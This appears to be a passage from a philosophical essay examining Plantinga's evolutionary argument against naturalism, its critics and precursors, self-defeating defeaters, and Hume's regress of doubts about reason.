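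She might instead argue from disagreement. Creatures like us could have evolved differently and come to hold other moral beliefs, and she could treat these counterparts as people who disagree with us. On the total evidence view, their disagreement matters only as far as their opinions are a good guide to what the moral evidence supports. So she has to credit them with some skill at judging moral evidence, and us with about as much, since otherwise one side could discount the other. But she concludes that selection left neither them nor us with any such skill. If she is right, their disagreement with us is not evidence about morality.

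## Plantinga's argument that naturalism with evolution defeats itself

A debunker of morality can try to keep perception and scientific reasoning out of the overlap, but in the case Plantinga presents in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, every faculty falls within it. He considers people who accept naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, and who also believe that human minds evolved as current biology describes. He argues that they have a reason to distrust all their faculties, and therefore whatever led them to naturalism.

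Plantinga is a Christian who does not object to evolution, since he thinks God could have guided it. In Korman's terms he is a conditional debunker, because he trusts his own faculties and argues only that naturalists cannot consistently trust theirs. The total overlap is therefore a problem he attributes to the naturalists' position, not a flaw in his own argument.

### Darwin, Balfour, Lewis and Anscombe

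Charles Darwin wrote in an 1881 letter that he always had a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals are "of any value or at all trustworthy". He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey. Plantinga uses the name "Darwin's Doubt" for the idea that unguided evolution would probably not produce reliable minds. But he grants in a note that Darwin was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions, not everyday beliefs such as that the teapot is in the cupboard.

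The philosopher Arthur Balfour published an argument against evolutionary naturalism in 1879, and Oppy quotes its main passage in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*. Balfour's evolutionists infer from some basic beliefs that a natural order produces all beliefs. They then conclude that any belief with such an origin is doubtful, including the basic ones. Balfour objects that they doubt these beliefs only because they were certain of them to begin with. Oppy, a naturalist, replies that nobody needs to be certain of their starting points. People can reason from beliefs that are very probable while admitting that those beliefs might be wrong. This is a fair answer to Balfour, but Plantinga's conclusion is much worse for naturalists than a lack of certainty.

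The best-known precursor to Plantinga's argument is the argument from reason in C. S. Lewis's *Miracles* (1947). Lewis argued that if naturalism is true, every thought results wholly from irrational causes. Since we dismiss a belief when we learn that it comes wholly from wishful thinking or insanity, he concluded that we would have to dismiss every belief, including naturalism.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised Lewis's argument at Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. She distinguished irrational causes of belief, such as wishful thinking, which tend to lead people into error, from merely non-rational ones, such as the firing of neurons, which give no reason to think that someone is reasoning badly. She also argued that "because" has several meanings, so a physical explanation of how someone came to a belief does not compete with the person's reasons for it. If those reasons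 are good and really are the person's own, the thought is rational, whatever its physical explanation. Lewis accepted much of this and rewrote his chapter for the 1960 edition.

Lewis's case depends on a distinction between causes and grounds, which the philosopher DePoe illustrates with two remarks about a grandfather. "Grandpa is ill because he ate lobster" gives a cause of the illness, while "Grandpa must be ill because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground for believing that he is ill. Lewis thought that reasoning requires seeing that one thing is a ground for another, and that a world made up only of causes and effects has no room for this. Plantinga calls Lewis's argument an ancestor of his own, but DePoe points out that Lewis argues that naturalism makes rational thought impossible, whereas Plantinga grants that unguided evolution could produce reliable minds and asks how likely this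 is. Anscombe's main criticism therefore has little force against Plantinga's argument. He accepts that some non-rational causes produce mostly true beliefs and others don't, and asks which kind a naturalist should expect to have produced her own beliefs.

### The steps

Plantinga first published the argument in 1991 and has revised it several times. Let R be the claim that our faculties are reliable, meaning that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. Let N be naturalism and E the claim that we evolved as current evolutionary theory describes. P(R/N&E) is then the probability that our faculties are reliable if naturalism and evolution are both true. Plantinga argues as follows:

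1. P(R/N&E) is either low or inscrutable, meaning that nobody can say what it is.
2. Anyone who believes N&E and sees this has a defeater for R.
3. A defeater for R is also a defeater for every belief that she takes her faculties to have produced, which is all of them.
4. She cannot defeat this defeater, because any argument for R would rely on the faculties in question.
5. N&E is one of her beliefs, so she cannot rationally believe it.

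Plantinga adds that evolution is "the only game in town" for a naturalist who wants to explain the variety of living things, so his argument also counts against naturalism by itself.

The charge is cognitive instability and not self-refutation, so N&E could still be true even if the argument succeeds.

### Paul and the tiger

Natural selection acts on what creatures do. Plantinga quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that nervous systems enable an animal to succeed at "feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing" and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". What a creature believes matters to its survival only through what it does, so Plantinga looks at how beliefs and behaviour might be related. To avoid relying on what we think we know about ourselves, he imagines creatures like us on a planet like Earth, who evolved without any guidance. He lists four possibilities:

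- **Idle beliefs.** Beliefs have no effect on behaviour. This view is called epiphenomenalism. T. H. Huxley, who introduced the name, compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does not influence the engine.
- **Idle content.** Beliefs affect behaviour, but not by virtue of what they are about. This is semantic epiphenomenalism. For comparison, a novel that falls off a shelf dents the floor because of its weight, and the dent would be the same if the novel told a different story. If a belief is a structure of neurons, its electrical activity moves the muscles, and its content may be as irrelevant as the story.
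- **Harmful beliefs.** The content of beliefs affects behaviour, but the creatures would be better off without it.
- **Useful beliefs.** The content of beliefs affects behaviour and helps the creatures survive and reproduce. This is the common-sense view.

If beliefs or their contents do not affect behaviour, selection cannot favour true beliefs over false ones, and Plantinga thinks it unlikely that most of the creatures' beliefs would be true. He thinks the same if beliefs affect behaviour in harmful ways, but considers this case too improbable to matter.

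Plantinga argues that even useful beliefs need not be true, because actions depend on desires as well as beliefs. He imagines a prehistoric hominid called Paul who sees a hungry tiger. Paul ought to run, and many combinations of belief and desire would make him do so. He might want to be eaten but think this tiger is unlikely to eat him, and run off to look for one that is more likely to. He might want to pet the tiger and believe that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Or he might think the tiger is the starting signal for a 1,600-metre race that he hopes to win.

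It is harder to imagine Paul doing well when nearly all of his beliefs are false. Plantinga suggests that Paul might repeat the same mistake across his beliefs. If he thinks that all the plants and animals around him are witches, his beliefs have the form "that witch is hungry", and all of them are false, though he still runs and eats when he should.

### The sum that comes to 0.41

Plantinga combines these cases into a weighted average. Let C be the claim that the content of beliefs affects behaviour. Leaving out harmful beliefs, C covers useful beliefs, and not-C covers idle beliefs and idle content. He suggests that the chance of reliable faculties is 0.9 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that, given naturalism and evolution, C has a probability of 0.3. Then

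P(R/N&E) = P(R/N&E&C) × P(C/N&E) + P(R/N&E&not-C) × P(not-C/N&E)

= 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7

= 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41.

Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation here "laughable" and says he wants only rough estimates. He notes that raising his 0.9 estimate to 1 gives 0.44, and that treating C and not-C as equally likely gives 0.55. He thinks neither change makes a significant difference. But he called the probability low because it was below 0.5, and 0.55 is above 0.5. With his other estimates unchanged, the total is 0.2 + 0.7 × P(C/N&E), which exceeds 0.5 when P(C/N&E) is above about 0.43.

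Crossing this line may not help a naturalist much, though. Few people would rely on a thermometer with a 55 per cent chance of being reliable. To trust her faculties because of this sum, she needs a result well above one half, which she can get only if C is very probable. The 0.3 is therefore the most important number in the sum.

Plantinga's reason for the 0.3 is that nearly all naturalists are materialists, who think a person is wholly physical. On that view a belief is presumably a neural structure, and it is hard to see how its content could affect behavior, since the same structure with different content would apparently move the same muscles.

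Draper (2007), in *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism*, objects that naturalists need not be materialists. They deny the supernatural, but they can hold that brains have conscious states that can't be captured in terms of publicly observable properties, and that these states are as natural as any others. Draper defends a "sensible naturalism" on which beliefs affect behaviour because of their content, and having that content is not the same as having certain publicly observable properties. He thinks nobody could have worked out in advance whether unguided evolution would produce minds of this sort, so the weights in the sum are inscrutable. He grants for the sake of argument that R is improbable on the other kinds of naturalism, but argues that it is highly probable on his own, so the total could be high or low.

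### A thousand beliefs

A materialist can reply that the content of a belief does affect behaviour, because having that content is the same thing as having certain neural properties, which affect behaviour. Plantinga answers that those neural properties would cause the same behaviour whether the belief was true or false. He concludes that a belief's being adaptive is no evidence that it is true, so we should give it a probability of about 0.5 of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs and reliability requires at least three quarters of them to be true, the probability that its faculties are reliable is below 1 in 10⁵⁸. For a single faculty with 100 beliefs, he estimates that the probability is no more than one in a million. Plantinga argues that the result is the same if content is a new property that arises when a neural structure becomes complex enough.

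The arithmetic is right, but it rests on two assumptions, that each belief has a probability of 0.5 and that the beliefs are independent.

If each belief has a 0.8 probability of being true instead of 0.5, and the beliefs are still independent, the probability that at least three quarters of the thousand are true is above 0.999. At 0.7, it is below one in a thousand. With so many independent beliefs, the result is close to zero if each belief's probability of being true is clearly below three quarters, and close to one if it is clearly above. The tiny number in Plantinga's result therefore adds little to the claim that each belief is no more likely to be true than false.

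Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, argues that this claim begs the question. Suppose a predator is as likely as not to be nearby. If a creature's belief that one is nearby still has only a 0.5 chance of being true, the creature is as likely to form the belief when there is no predator as when there is one, so its predator detection is useless. Marques Segundo compares this reasoning to hiring a watchman with no track record, assuming that each of his reports about criminals has an even chance of being right, and sacking him for unreliability because of that assumption.

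Plantinga's reason for the 0.5 is that the same neural state causes the same movements whether the belief is true or false. But whether those movements are adaptive depends on the circumstances. Suppose a neural state in Paul is the belief that a tiger is near, and it makes him run. It makes him run just as fast when there is no tiger, but then running only wastes energy and perhaps makes him miss a meal. The state helps him most if it tends to occur when a tiger is near, which is when the belief is true.

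Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, make a related point with a barometer. If you already know that a storm is coming, a barometer reading gives you no further evidence about whether it will rain tomorrow, but it can still be evidence if you don't know about the storm. Similarly, even if true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones among beliefs that produce adaptive behaviour, they may still be more likely to evolve in general, because they may produce adaptive behaviour more often.

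Plantinga could answer that the example assumes that Paul's neural state is about tigers. If a state's content has nothing to do with what triggers it, the state that occurs near tigers might be the belief that a race is starting. The disagreement is about what gives a belief its content. Oppy says that mental states are neural states with the right evolutionary and social history and the right causal connections to their surroundings. On a view like this, a state that tigers have regularly triggered is plausibly a belief about tigers, and 0.5 is the wrong number. Plantinga considers a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske one of the most promising attempts to explain how content could have causal effects, but he rejects it, partly because he thinks it implies that no two distinct beliefs could be logically equivalent.

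The assumption of independence is even less plausible, because beliefs from one faculty tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a creature's eyes are either good, in which case 95 per cent of its visual beliefs are true, or bad, in which case only 5 per cent are, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each of its thousand beliefs still has a 0.5 chance of being true. But the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is about one half, whereas Plantinga's calculation gives less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

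### Whether true beliefs help creatures survive

Suppose the content of beliefs does affect behaviour. Draper imagines finding an alligator in his bathtub. He might survive with false beliefs, such as that the animal is a dangerous mermaid. But most false beliefs he could have, such as that the tub is empty, that the alligator is gentle, or that he could easily overpower it, would get him hurt. He is much more likely to survive if his beliefs about the tub are mostly true. Plantinga's example of Paul shows only that survival doesn't guarantee true beliefs, and Draper points out that it can still be strong evidence for them.

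Plantinga replies that for every useful true belief there is a useful false one, as the witches illustrate. Draper, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, answers that a person who believes "this witch is a dangerous alligator" also believes, at least implicitly, that this is dangerous and that this is an alligator, so most of what she believes is true. Stranger errors could repair the example, but it would then be doubtful that anyone's ancestors ever made them, and selection can only act on variants that exist. Fitelson and Sober observe that zebras run from lions instead of shooting at them with machine guns because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running works better.

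Marques Segundo says that biologists would want a model that compares creatures with more and less reliable faculties and accounts for what they give up for accuracy. He compares the problem to choosing a goalkeeper. A team with an excellent defence might do best to hire a mediocre one and save money, but the fact that a team could win with a bad goalkeeper is no reason to expect it to hire one.

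Some researchers have built such models, and a few of the results seem to support Plantinga. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), the psychologist Donald Hoffman and four colleagues prove a theorem about two imaginary animals. One uses its senses to work out what the world is most probably like and acts on that. The other uses them only to get the highest payoff, and it drives the first to extinction. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) replies that animals need accurate internal models of their surroundings for vision, so in this case "fitness needs truth".

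Hoffman's approach has its own problem of overlap, because biologists normally describe evolution in terms of bodies and DNA, which the approach treats as possible illusions. *Objects of consciousness* addresses this by identifying the core of Darwin's theory as an abstract procedure of variation, selection and retention, which can be applied without assuming that bodies or DNA exist when nobody perceives them.

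Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, give a small example that helps to interpret such results. A world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a creature has to say what the first digit is. A creature that registers only the first digit has one bit of information and is always right. Another creature can identify 01 and 11 but confuses 00 with 10. It has 1.5 bits on average but is right only 75 per cent of the time. The first creature does better with less information, but it believes nothing false, because it has no opinion about the second digit. It would do no better than guessing if it had to name the second digit or say whether the digits differ, so a creature with many different tasks needs to distinguish more states. In a model that supported Plantinga, selection would have to favour creatures whose beliefs are mostly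 false, not just creatures that ignore much of what is there.

False alarms are a better example for Plantinga. Blondé (2023), in *EVAAN*, takes a case from an earlier defender of the argument in which a cautious animal often believes that a predator is nearby when there is none. This can be adaptive, because running needlessly is less harmful than being eaten. Most of the animal's beliefs that a predator is present may then be false. But this is a bias towards one kind of error on one subject, and it helps only because the animal's alarms are related to the presence of predators, which random alarms would not be.

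### From a low probability to a defeater

Even if P(R/N&E) is low or inscrutable, Plantinga still has to show that a naturalist who sees this should stop believing that her faculties are reliable. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Plantinga (2000) compares faculties to measuring instruments and gives two examples of instruments with a dubious origin. In one, you learn that your thermometer comes from a factory whose owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes at least some of his instruments unreliable. You can't say how likely it is that yours works. If it reads 30°F and you have no other information, you shouldn't believe that it is 30°F outside.

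In the other example, you land on a distant planet and find something like a radio, which produces English sentences on matters you know nothing about, such as whether Caesar had eggs on toast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. At first you believe the sentences. Then you realise you have no idea who made the device or what it is for, and Plantinga says you should stop believing what it produces.

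Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, points out that a low or inscrutable probability is usually no defeater. If he is dealt five cards, the particular hand he holds is very improbable given almost anything else he knows, but he can see the cards. Plantinga agrees that there is no general rule, so he has to explain why the origin of our faculties is a special case. Merricks argues that Plantinga's analogies don't help, because a naturalist starts out justified in trusting her faculties. He suggests comparing her to someone who has used a telephone for years without trouble and then learns that nearly all phones from the same company are unreliable. The obvious conclusion is that this person was lucky to get a reliable one.

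The telephone is a poor comparison too. Merricks trusts it because of its record, and he can check that record without the telephone, for example when a friend turns up at the time they agreed on. A naturalist has no record of her faculties except the one they supply. Merricks could reply that people are justified in trusting their faculties without any record, as Plantinga also believes. That may be right, but people can lose this kind of justification. Aisha, the pilot, starts out justified in trusting her arithmetic, and she loses that justification when she learns how often people at her altitude get such calculations wrong. Her case is a better example for Plantinga than the radio, because it suggests that a low probability can defeat a trust that was justified to begin with, at least when the probability concerns something that affects how the faculty works.

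Draper agrees that a low value of P(R/N&E) would defeat a naturalist's trust in her faculties, but he thinks the value is inscrutable and that this leaves her trust intact. He finds Plantinga's thermometer example ambiguous. If you never had a reason to trust the thermometer, you still have none after learning about the factory, but your situation then differs from the naturalist's. If you had a good reason that didn't depend on a mistake about where the thermometer came from, unhelpful news about its origin doesn't take that reason away.

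Draper is right about news that is merely unhelpful, but learning that a Luddite is sabotaging thermometers is worse than unhelpful. For the analogy to fit, Plantinga would need a reason to think that evolution works against true belief, or at least that it often leaves creatures without it, and that would be an argument that the probability is low. If we can say only that we don't know the probability, a naturalist is like someone who learns that her thermometer came from a factory she has never heard of.

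Draper also considers theists who accept evolution. The probability that our faculties are reliable given evolution alone, without any assumption about God, is inscrutable too, but this doesn't worry those theists because evolution is not all they believe about our origins. A naturalist can say the same about N&E if she also believes that the content of beliefs affects behaviour.

Fitelson and Sober think that Plantinga also goes wrong at the next step, from doubt about R, the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true, to doubt about everything. Someone who gives up the claim that at least 90 per cent of her beliefs are true can still think that at least half are. To reach his conclusion, Plantinga has to show that she should also give up the claim that a fair minority of her beliefs are true. Fitelson and Sober would rather replace R with separate claims about how reliable we are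 on each subject, so that a person can doubt her opinions about economics and still trust her eyesight.

### Why Plantinga thinks the doubt is permanent

You can normally defeat a defeater. In Plantinga's example, you believe that a man swims well because you know he is a lifeguard. You then learn that he is Frisian and that 45 per cent of Frisian lifeguards are poor swimmers, which gives you a reason to doubt your belief. But then you learn that he graduated from a lifeguarding school that gives its degree only to excellent swimmers, and your belief is justified again.

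Plantinga argues that a naturalist can never recover in this way. If she had scientists test her faculties, she would rely on those same faculties in believing that the laboratory exists and that its report was favorable. Any argument for R has premises, and she has the same reason to doubt each premise as to doubt R. This is the epistemic circularity that stopped Aisha from checking her arithmetic by doing more arithmetic.

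Fitelson and Sober objected that a naturalist might have other grounds for believing R, so a low P(R/N&E) need not settle what she should think. The probability of drawing the seven of diamonds from a pack of cards is only 1 in 52, but drawing it doesn't lead anyone to conclude that something is wrong with the pack. Similarly, reliable minds might be an unlikely outcome of evolution and still be the outcome we got. Plantinga's point about circularity is the natural reply, since a naturalist has to use her faculties to find out whether they are reliable. But that reply is good only if she has already lost the right to rely on them, so it cannot also be the reason she loses it. O'Connor, in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism?*, holds that people may reasonably suppose that their faculties are basically reliable even if there is no non-circular evidence for this.

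Plantinga recognises the further complication that a doubt about all of a person's beliefs also covers the beliefs that led to the doubt.

### Whether theists are better off

Theists also cannot prove that their faculties are reliable without using them. But Plantinga thinks they lack the naturalist's reason to doubt those faculties, because they believe that God made human beings in his image, with the capacity for knowledge.

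Plantinga originally also gave a more direct argument, which he called preliminary, that naturalism with evolution is probably false. He set P(R) close to 1 because he believed R. He also held that R is improbable given N&E and probable given traditional theism, and that these two theories are the only serious candidates and about equally likely before one considers R. Fitelson and Sober showed that these claims contradict each other. Even if R were certain given theism and had a probability of 0.2 given N&E, P(R) would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is far from 1. Plantinga has acknowledged an error in the preliminary argument, but he says that he has repaired it and that the error doesn't affect his main argument.

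Critics also doubt that theism predicts the minds we have. Psychologists have found that people reason with short cuts that lead to systematic errors. Fitelson and Sober say that an evolutionist would expect people to do well on practical matters that affect survival and worse on philosophy, theology and theoretical science. They add that it is not obvious why an all-powerful and benevolent God would produce this pattern. *What's wrong with the evolutionary argument against naturalism?* contains the same objection and adds that people learn much of what they know from their culture, so natural selection doesn't have to supply it. Theists can answer that God had a reason to give us limited minds, such as helping us develop our characters. Marques Segundo replies that guided evolution becomes very hard to test if its defenders can add such a reason whenever the facts don't fit.

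In *But Theists Do It Too*, Licon uses the appeal to God's reasons against Plantinga. Theists generally say that much about God's intentions is unknown to us, so God might want us to have unreliable faculties for the sake of some good we can't see. If theists can't rule this out, the probability that our faculties are reliable given theism is inscrutable, and by Plantinga's own standard they should give up all their beliefs, including their belief in God.

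Theism as Plantinga understands it includes the claim that God intends us to have knowledge, which makes R probable. But a naturalist can add the claim that the content of beliefs guides what people do, and Draper estimates that this makes R probable too. The theist and the naturalist both reached their added claims with their own faculties, so if Plantinga demands support that doesn't depend on those faculties, both claims fail. Without that demand, he has to attack the naturalist's claim directly, by showing that content probably makes no difference to behaviour if naturalism is true. The comparison with theism therefore depends on the same question as the 0.3 in his sum.

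Other writers have applied the same form of argument to other views. *Sola Scriptura and the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2025) applies it to Protestants who treat scripture as the highest authority and believe that the Catholic and Eastern churches have fallen into doctrinal error. It argues that if those churches went wrong, it is improbable that any Protestant forms reliable beliefs about controversial doctrines, including the doctrine that scripture is the highest authority.

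### Beliefs that have little to do with survival

Our ancestors could run from tigers without having correct opinions about the ultimate nature of the world. Fitelson and Sober accept that this raises a real question for people who believe in evolution. A device that works well in the environment where it evolved may work badly elsewhere, and our minds may be good at simple perceptual tasks and much worse at theory. Evolution is a theory, so its defenders should be modest about it. But they add that this weakness at theory is only a possibility, because a rule of inference that helps people avoid tigers may also work well in quantum physics.

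Blondé makes a narrower argument. He concedes that unguided evolution would often give people true beliefs about things they can check. Groups had reason to choose leaders whose checkable claims turned out to be true, and people had reason to prefer such partners. If Paul told the others that a tiger is the starting signal for a race, they could point out that there is no finish line. But nobody could check opinions about whether anything supernatural exists, so nothing would have made those opinions reliable. Blondé concludes that if naturalism and evolution are both true, belief in naturalism is unreliable.

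This version does not threaten the evidence for evolution, such as fossils and the beaks of finches, which people can check. It also comes close to what Darwin was probably worried about. Draper, who anticipated such an argument, replies that scientific beliefs come from the same psychological mechanisms as everyday ones, and that a case for naturalism can be scientific in a broad sense. His point about mechanisms is convincing for biology, where experiments and observations correct people's mistakes. It is less convincing for naturalism, unless observations can count against naturalism in a similar way.

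Plantinga too has a version that concerns only metaphysical beliefs, which are beliefs about what fundamentally exists. Oppy answers that we already know people are unreliable about metaphysics, because metaphysicians agree on almost nothing. People would be just as unreliable about it if God existed, so this is no special problem for naturalists.

Oppy adds that someone can admit to being unreliable in metaphysics and still hold metaphysical beliefs. Suppose a philosopher has 100 independent metaphysical opinions and is 60 per cent confident of each. She expects about 60 to be true, and the chance that at least 75 are true is about one in 800. By Plantinga's standard of three quarters, she should be almost sure that she is not reliable, but she can consistently think that each of her opinions is more likely true than false. She still needs a reason for being 60 per cent confident rather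 than 50, and widespread disagreement among philosophers makes that reason harder to find. The narrower argument therefore supports holding naturalism tentatively, along with theism and most other metaphysical views.

It is also a reason to hold the narrower argument tentatively. Plantinga's premises about what gives beliefs their content, and about when a probability amounts to a defeater, are philosophical opinions that nobody can check by observation. If these premises persuaded a naturalist to distrust all such opinions, she would have to distrust the premises too.

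## What follows when an argument defeats its own support

Suppose a naturalist accepts Plantinga's argument and stops trusting her faculties, then notices that she used those same faculties to follow the argument. She could decide that the argument has failed and trust her faculties again. She could treat the result as a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes an assumption by deriving a contradiction from it, and conclude that her faculties are unreliable. She could swing back and forth between trust and distrust. Or she could suspend judgement about whether her faculties are reliable. The right response depends mostly on which of the faculties she doubts are also ones the argument relies on, and on what reason for doubt she has left.

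### Why "nobody can rationally believe it" does not mean "it is false"

Critics of a debunking theory sometimes go further and conclude that the theory is false, usually through two mistaken steps.

Chevarie-Cossette discusses an example of the first step that concerns the error theory about what we ought to do or believe. Critics argue that if this theory is true, there are no reasons for belief, and therefore no reason to believe the theory. The philosopher Bart Streumer, who defends the theory, objects that it follows only that there is no reason to believe the theory *if it is true*. To drop the "if", a critic could add that there is never any reason to believe a false theory. But Aristotle's physics is false, and scholars had good reasons to believe it until Galileo. Chevarie-Cossette agrees with Streumer about this.

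The second step goes from "there is no reason to believe this" to "this is false". Nobody has any reason to believe that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on the day he died, but he may have. In *Sin and Knowledge*, Plantinga says that someone who loses her trust in her faculties should be agnostic about whether they are reliable, and that reason does not require her to believe that they are unreliable.

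### When trust comes back

Woods (2019) argues that we can resist some challenges to our beliefs because the challenges are self-effacing, meaning that they remove their own grounds. This is right in some cases. Suppose a detective has statements from a neighbour and a shopkeeper who were at the same party, and the shopkeeper says that both of them were too drunk to remember anything. If he was that drunk, his opinion of the neighbour is worthless. If he wasn't, he has said something false about himself and may have done the same about the neighbour. Either way, the detective has little reason left to doubt the neighbour. The shopkeeper's memory is the only thing that his claim both relies on and calls into question, and the neighbour's memory doesn't depend on it.

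Suppose a travel writer says on the last page of his book that he wrote all of it, including that page, while delirious. You can't rely on this remark, because if it is true, he was delirious when he wrote it. But you wouldn't go back to trusting the rest of the book either. A healthy writer probably wouldn't have written that page, and whatever is wrong with it is probably wrong with the others.

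When an argument casts doubt on all of a person's faculties, she is usually in the position of the book's reader, not the detective. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume rejects a quick answer to sceptics that overlooks this. The answer is that if the sceptic's reasoning is strong, reason has some authority after all, and if it is weak, it can't discredit people's other conclusions. Hume compares reason to a monarch whose enemy can act only with a document that she has sealed herself. At first the document has as much authority as she has. As the enemy uses it to weaken her, it loses authority too, until neither has any left, so the enemy's defeat doesn't restore her power. Machuca mentions a recent philosopher, Andrew Moon, who also holds that a self-defeating argument can still defeat the beliefs it targets.

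### Russell's reductio

Bertrand Russell thought that this sort of collapse could show that a view is false. Naive realism is the view that things are what they seem, so that grass is green, stones are hard and snow is cold in just the way we experience them. In 1940 Russell argued that naive realism leads to physics, and that physics, if true, shows naive realism to be false, because the greenness of grass as physicists describe it is very different from the greenness we experience. He concluded that naive realism is false if it is true, and therefore that it is false.

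The same reasoning about any faculty F goes as follows:

1. Suppose that F is reliable.
2. Then the theory that people have built on F's outputs is true.
3. According to that theory, F is not reliable.
4. So if F is reliable, F is not reliable.
5. So F is not reliable.

The move from 4 to 5 is valid, since a claim that implies its own denial can't be true. Like Sterpetti's debunker, someone who argues this way only borrows the theory from people who trust F. Machuca quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that a sceptic is "within his rights in assuming science in order to refute science".

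The weak point is usually step 2, as it was in Sterpetti's argument about evolution, because a reliable faculty may still have got the theory wrong. Russell avoids this problem because he defines naive realism as allowing no exceptions, so a single exception refutes it. His conclusion is modest for the same reason. A physicist reading an instrument needs the pointer to be where it seems to be, but doesn't need the dial to have the colour it seems to have. Someone who gives up naive realism about colours can therefore keep it about positions, and go on believing in physics for the same reasons as before.

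Step 3 can fail as well. Suppose that Aisha, the pilot with the dead radio, tries to show by reductio that her arithmetic is unreliable. If it is reliable, she has been above 12,500 feet for fifty minutes, and people who stay that high for that long often calculate badly. Her conclusion doesn't follow, because if her arithmetic is reliable, she is one of the people the altitude hasn't affected. A reductio needs a theory that allows no exceptions, and most debunking theories are only about what is likely. Even if Plantinga is right that unguided evolution would probably not produce reliable minds, a naturalist can't deduce from this that her own mind is unreliable.

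Anyone who uses a reductio must also keep trusting some reasoning. She has to work out what follows from a supposition, remember the earlier steps, and accept the rule that a claim which implies its own denial is false. She can do this consistently if F is perception. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, whom Plantinga quotes, would ask why she trusts reason more than perception, since "they came both out of the same shop". She can answer that she has found a particular conflict in her perceptions and none in her logic. But if F includes reasoning, she can't give this answer, and at step 5 she loses her grounds for the inference that led there. The reductio may still show a person who trusts reason that her position is incoherent, but it can't give her a justified belief that reason is unreliable.

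### Plantinga's loop

In a 1993 passage that Machuca quotes, Plantinga describes what might happen to a naturalist who accepts his argument. She starts by trusting her faculties and believing in naturalism and evolution. The argument then leads her to stop trusting her faculties. But she used those faculties to follow the argument, so she stops trusting the argument too. That leaves her with no reason to doubt her faculties, so she trusts them again. Plantinga's argument then looks as good to her as it did at the start. Plantinga writes that after a few trips around this loop, one might give up and join Hume in a game of backgammon.

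In *Sin and Knowledge* he denies that she ever regains her original trust in her faculties. He calls her doubt "a self-defeating defeater", but says that whatever defeats the doubt also defeats the trust. She dropped the doubt because she couldn't rely on anything her faculties produced, and they also produced her belief that they are reliable. If she keeps the whole argument in mind at once, she stays in doubt.

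If Plantinga is right about this, going round the loop is a sign that she is attending to one part of the argument at a time. When she thinks about the doubt, she forgets its source, and when she thinks about its source, she forgets that her trust came from the same source. She might also go round because she assumes she must trust her faculties completely or not at all, which leaves her no middle position. Neither gives her a good reason to keep alternating between trust and doubt.

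Machuca finds the same pattern in the dispute about conciliationism. A conciliationist who meets an equally capable opponent of the view has to move towards the opponent's opinion, and so become less confident in conciliationism. That gives her less reason to defer to her opponent, so her original reasons push her confidence back up, and then she has to lower it again. In this case it is easy to imagine her settling at a level of confidence where the two pressures balance.

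### Hume's evening

In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of Book 1 of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume thinks he has shown that the understanding, when it follows only its most general principles, destroys the evidence for every belief. People escape this only because long and subtle reasoning makes little impression on them. He asks whether we should therefore make it a rule to ignore such reasoning. The rule would end science and philosophy, and the only argument for it is itself subtle. But if we reject the rule, subtle reasoning undermines all our beliefs. He concludes that we can choose only between "a false reason and none at all", and says he doesn't know what ought to be done.

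Hume knows that in practice people forget about the problem. After he has dined, played backgammon and talked with friends for three or four hours, his doubts seem cold and ridiculous. When his curiosity returns he goes back to philosophy, but he says that a true sceptic is "diffident of his philosophical doubts, as well as of his philosophical conviction".

Millican (2024), in *Hume's Sceptical Crisis, and His Second Thoughts*, summarises the position Hume reaches in the earlier chapters: our beliefs are rationally unsustainable, but people can't keep up such radical scepticism. On this reading, Hume regains his trust by going out to dinner, whereas Plantinga's naturalist regains it by finding a fault in his doubts. Dinner would restore Hume's trust even if the argument for doubt were perfect, so his recovery is good evidence of how firmly people hold their beliefs but very little evidence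 that they should.

### How much confidence survives repeated doubt

Hume argues that the understanding destroys itself through a regress of doubts. When we judge something, we should allow for how often we have been wrong about such things. But our estimate of how often we go wrong is also a judgement and may be mistaken, so we should allow for that too, and so on without end. Hume says that each allowance weakens the original belief and that nothing finite can survive endless reductions, so in the end no belief or evidence would be left.

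Suppose you are 0.9 confident of your answer to a yes-or-no question. A doubt about your judgement takes away some of your reason for the answer without giving you any reason for the opposite answer, so it should move you towards 0.5, not towards 0. If each round of doubt removes a tenth of the remaining margin above 0.5, your confidence falls to 0.86, then 0.824, then about 0.79. It is about 0.64 after ten rounds and about 0.502 after fifty. The margin shrinks towards nothing, which agrees with Hume's claim that the process would end in a "total suspense of judgment".

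But the doubts may get smaller. Suppose that the first moves your confidence a tenth of the way to 0.5, the next a hundredth, the next a thousandth, and so on. Your confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.86, then to 0.8564, then to about 0.8560, and it settles near 0.856. Although there are infinitely many doubts, all those after the first together lower your confidence by less than half a percentage point.

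Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, point out that Hume's claim about endless reductions is false as he states it, and that mathematicians of his time already knew this. They suggest he may have assumed that all the reductions are the same size, which he gives no reason to believe. They also ask why every doubt should lower your confidence. If you begin to doubt your first doubt, perhaps you were too hard on yourself, and some of your confidence should return. For example, if each new doubt undoes a tenth of the previous change, your confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.86, back up to 0.864, down to 0.8636, and stays close to that. Hume rules out this pattern by saying that every doubt diminishes the original belief, but he doesn't explain why.

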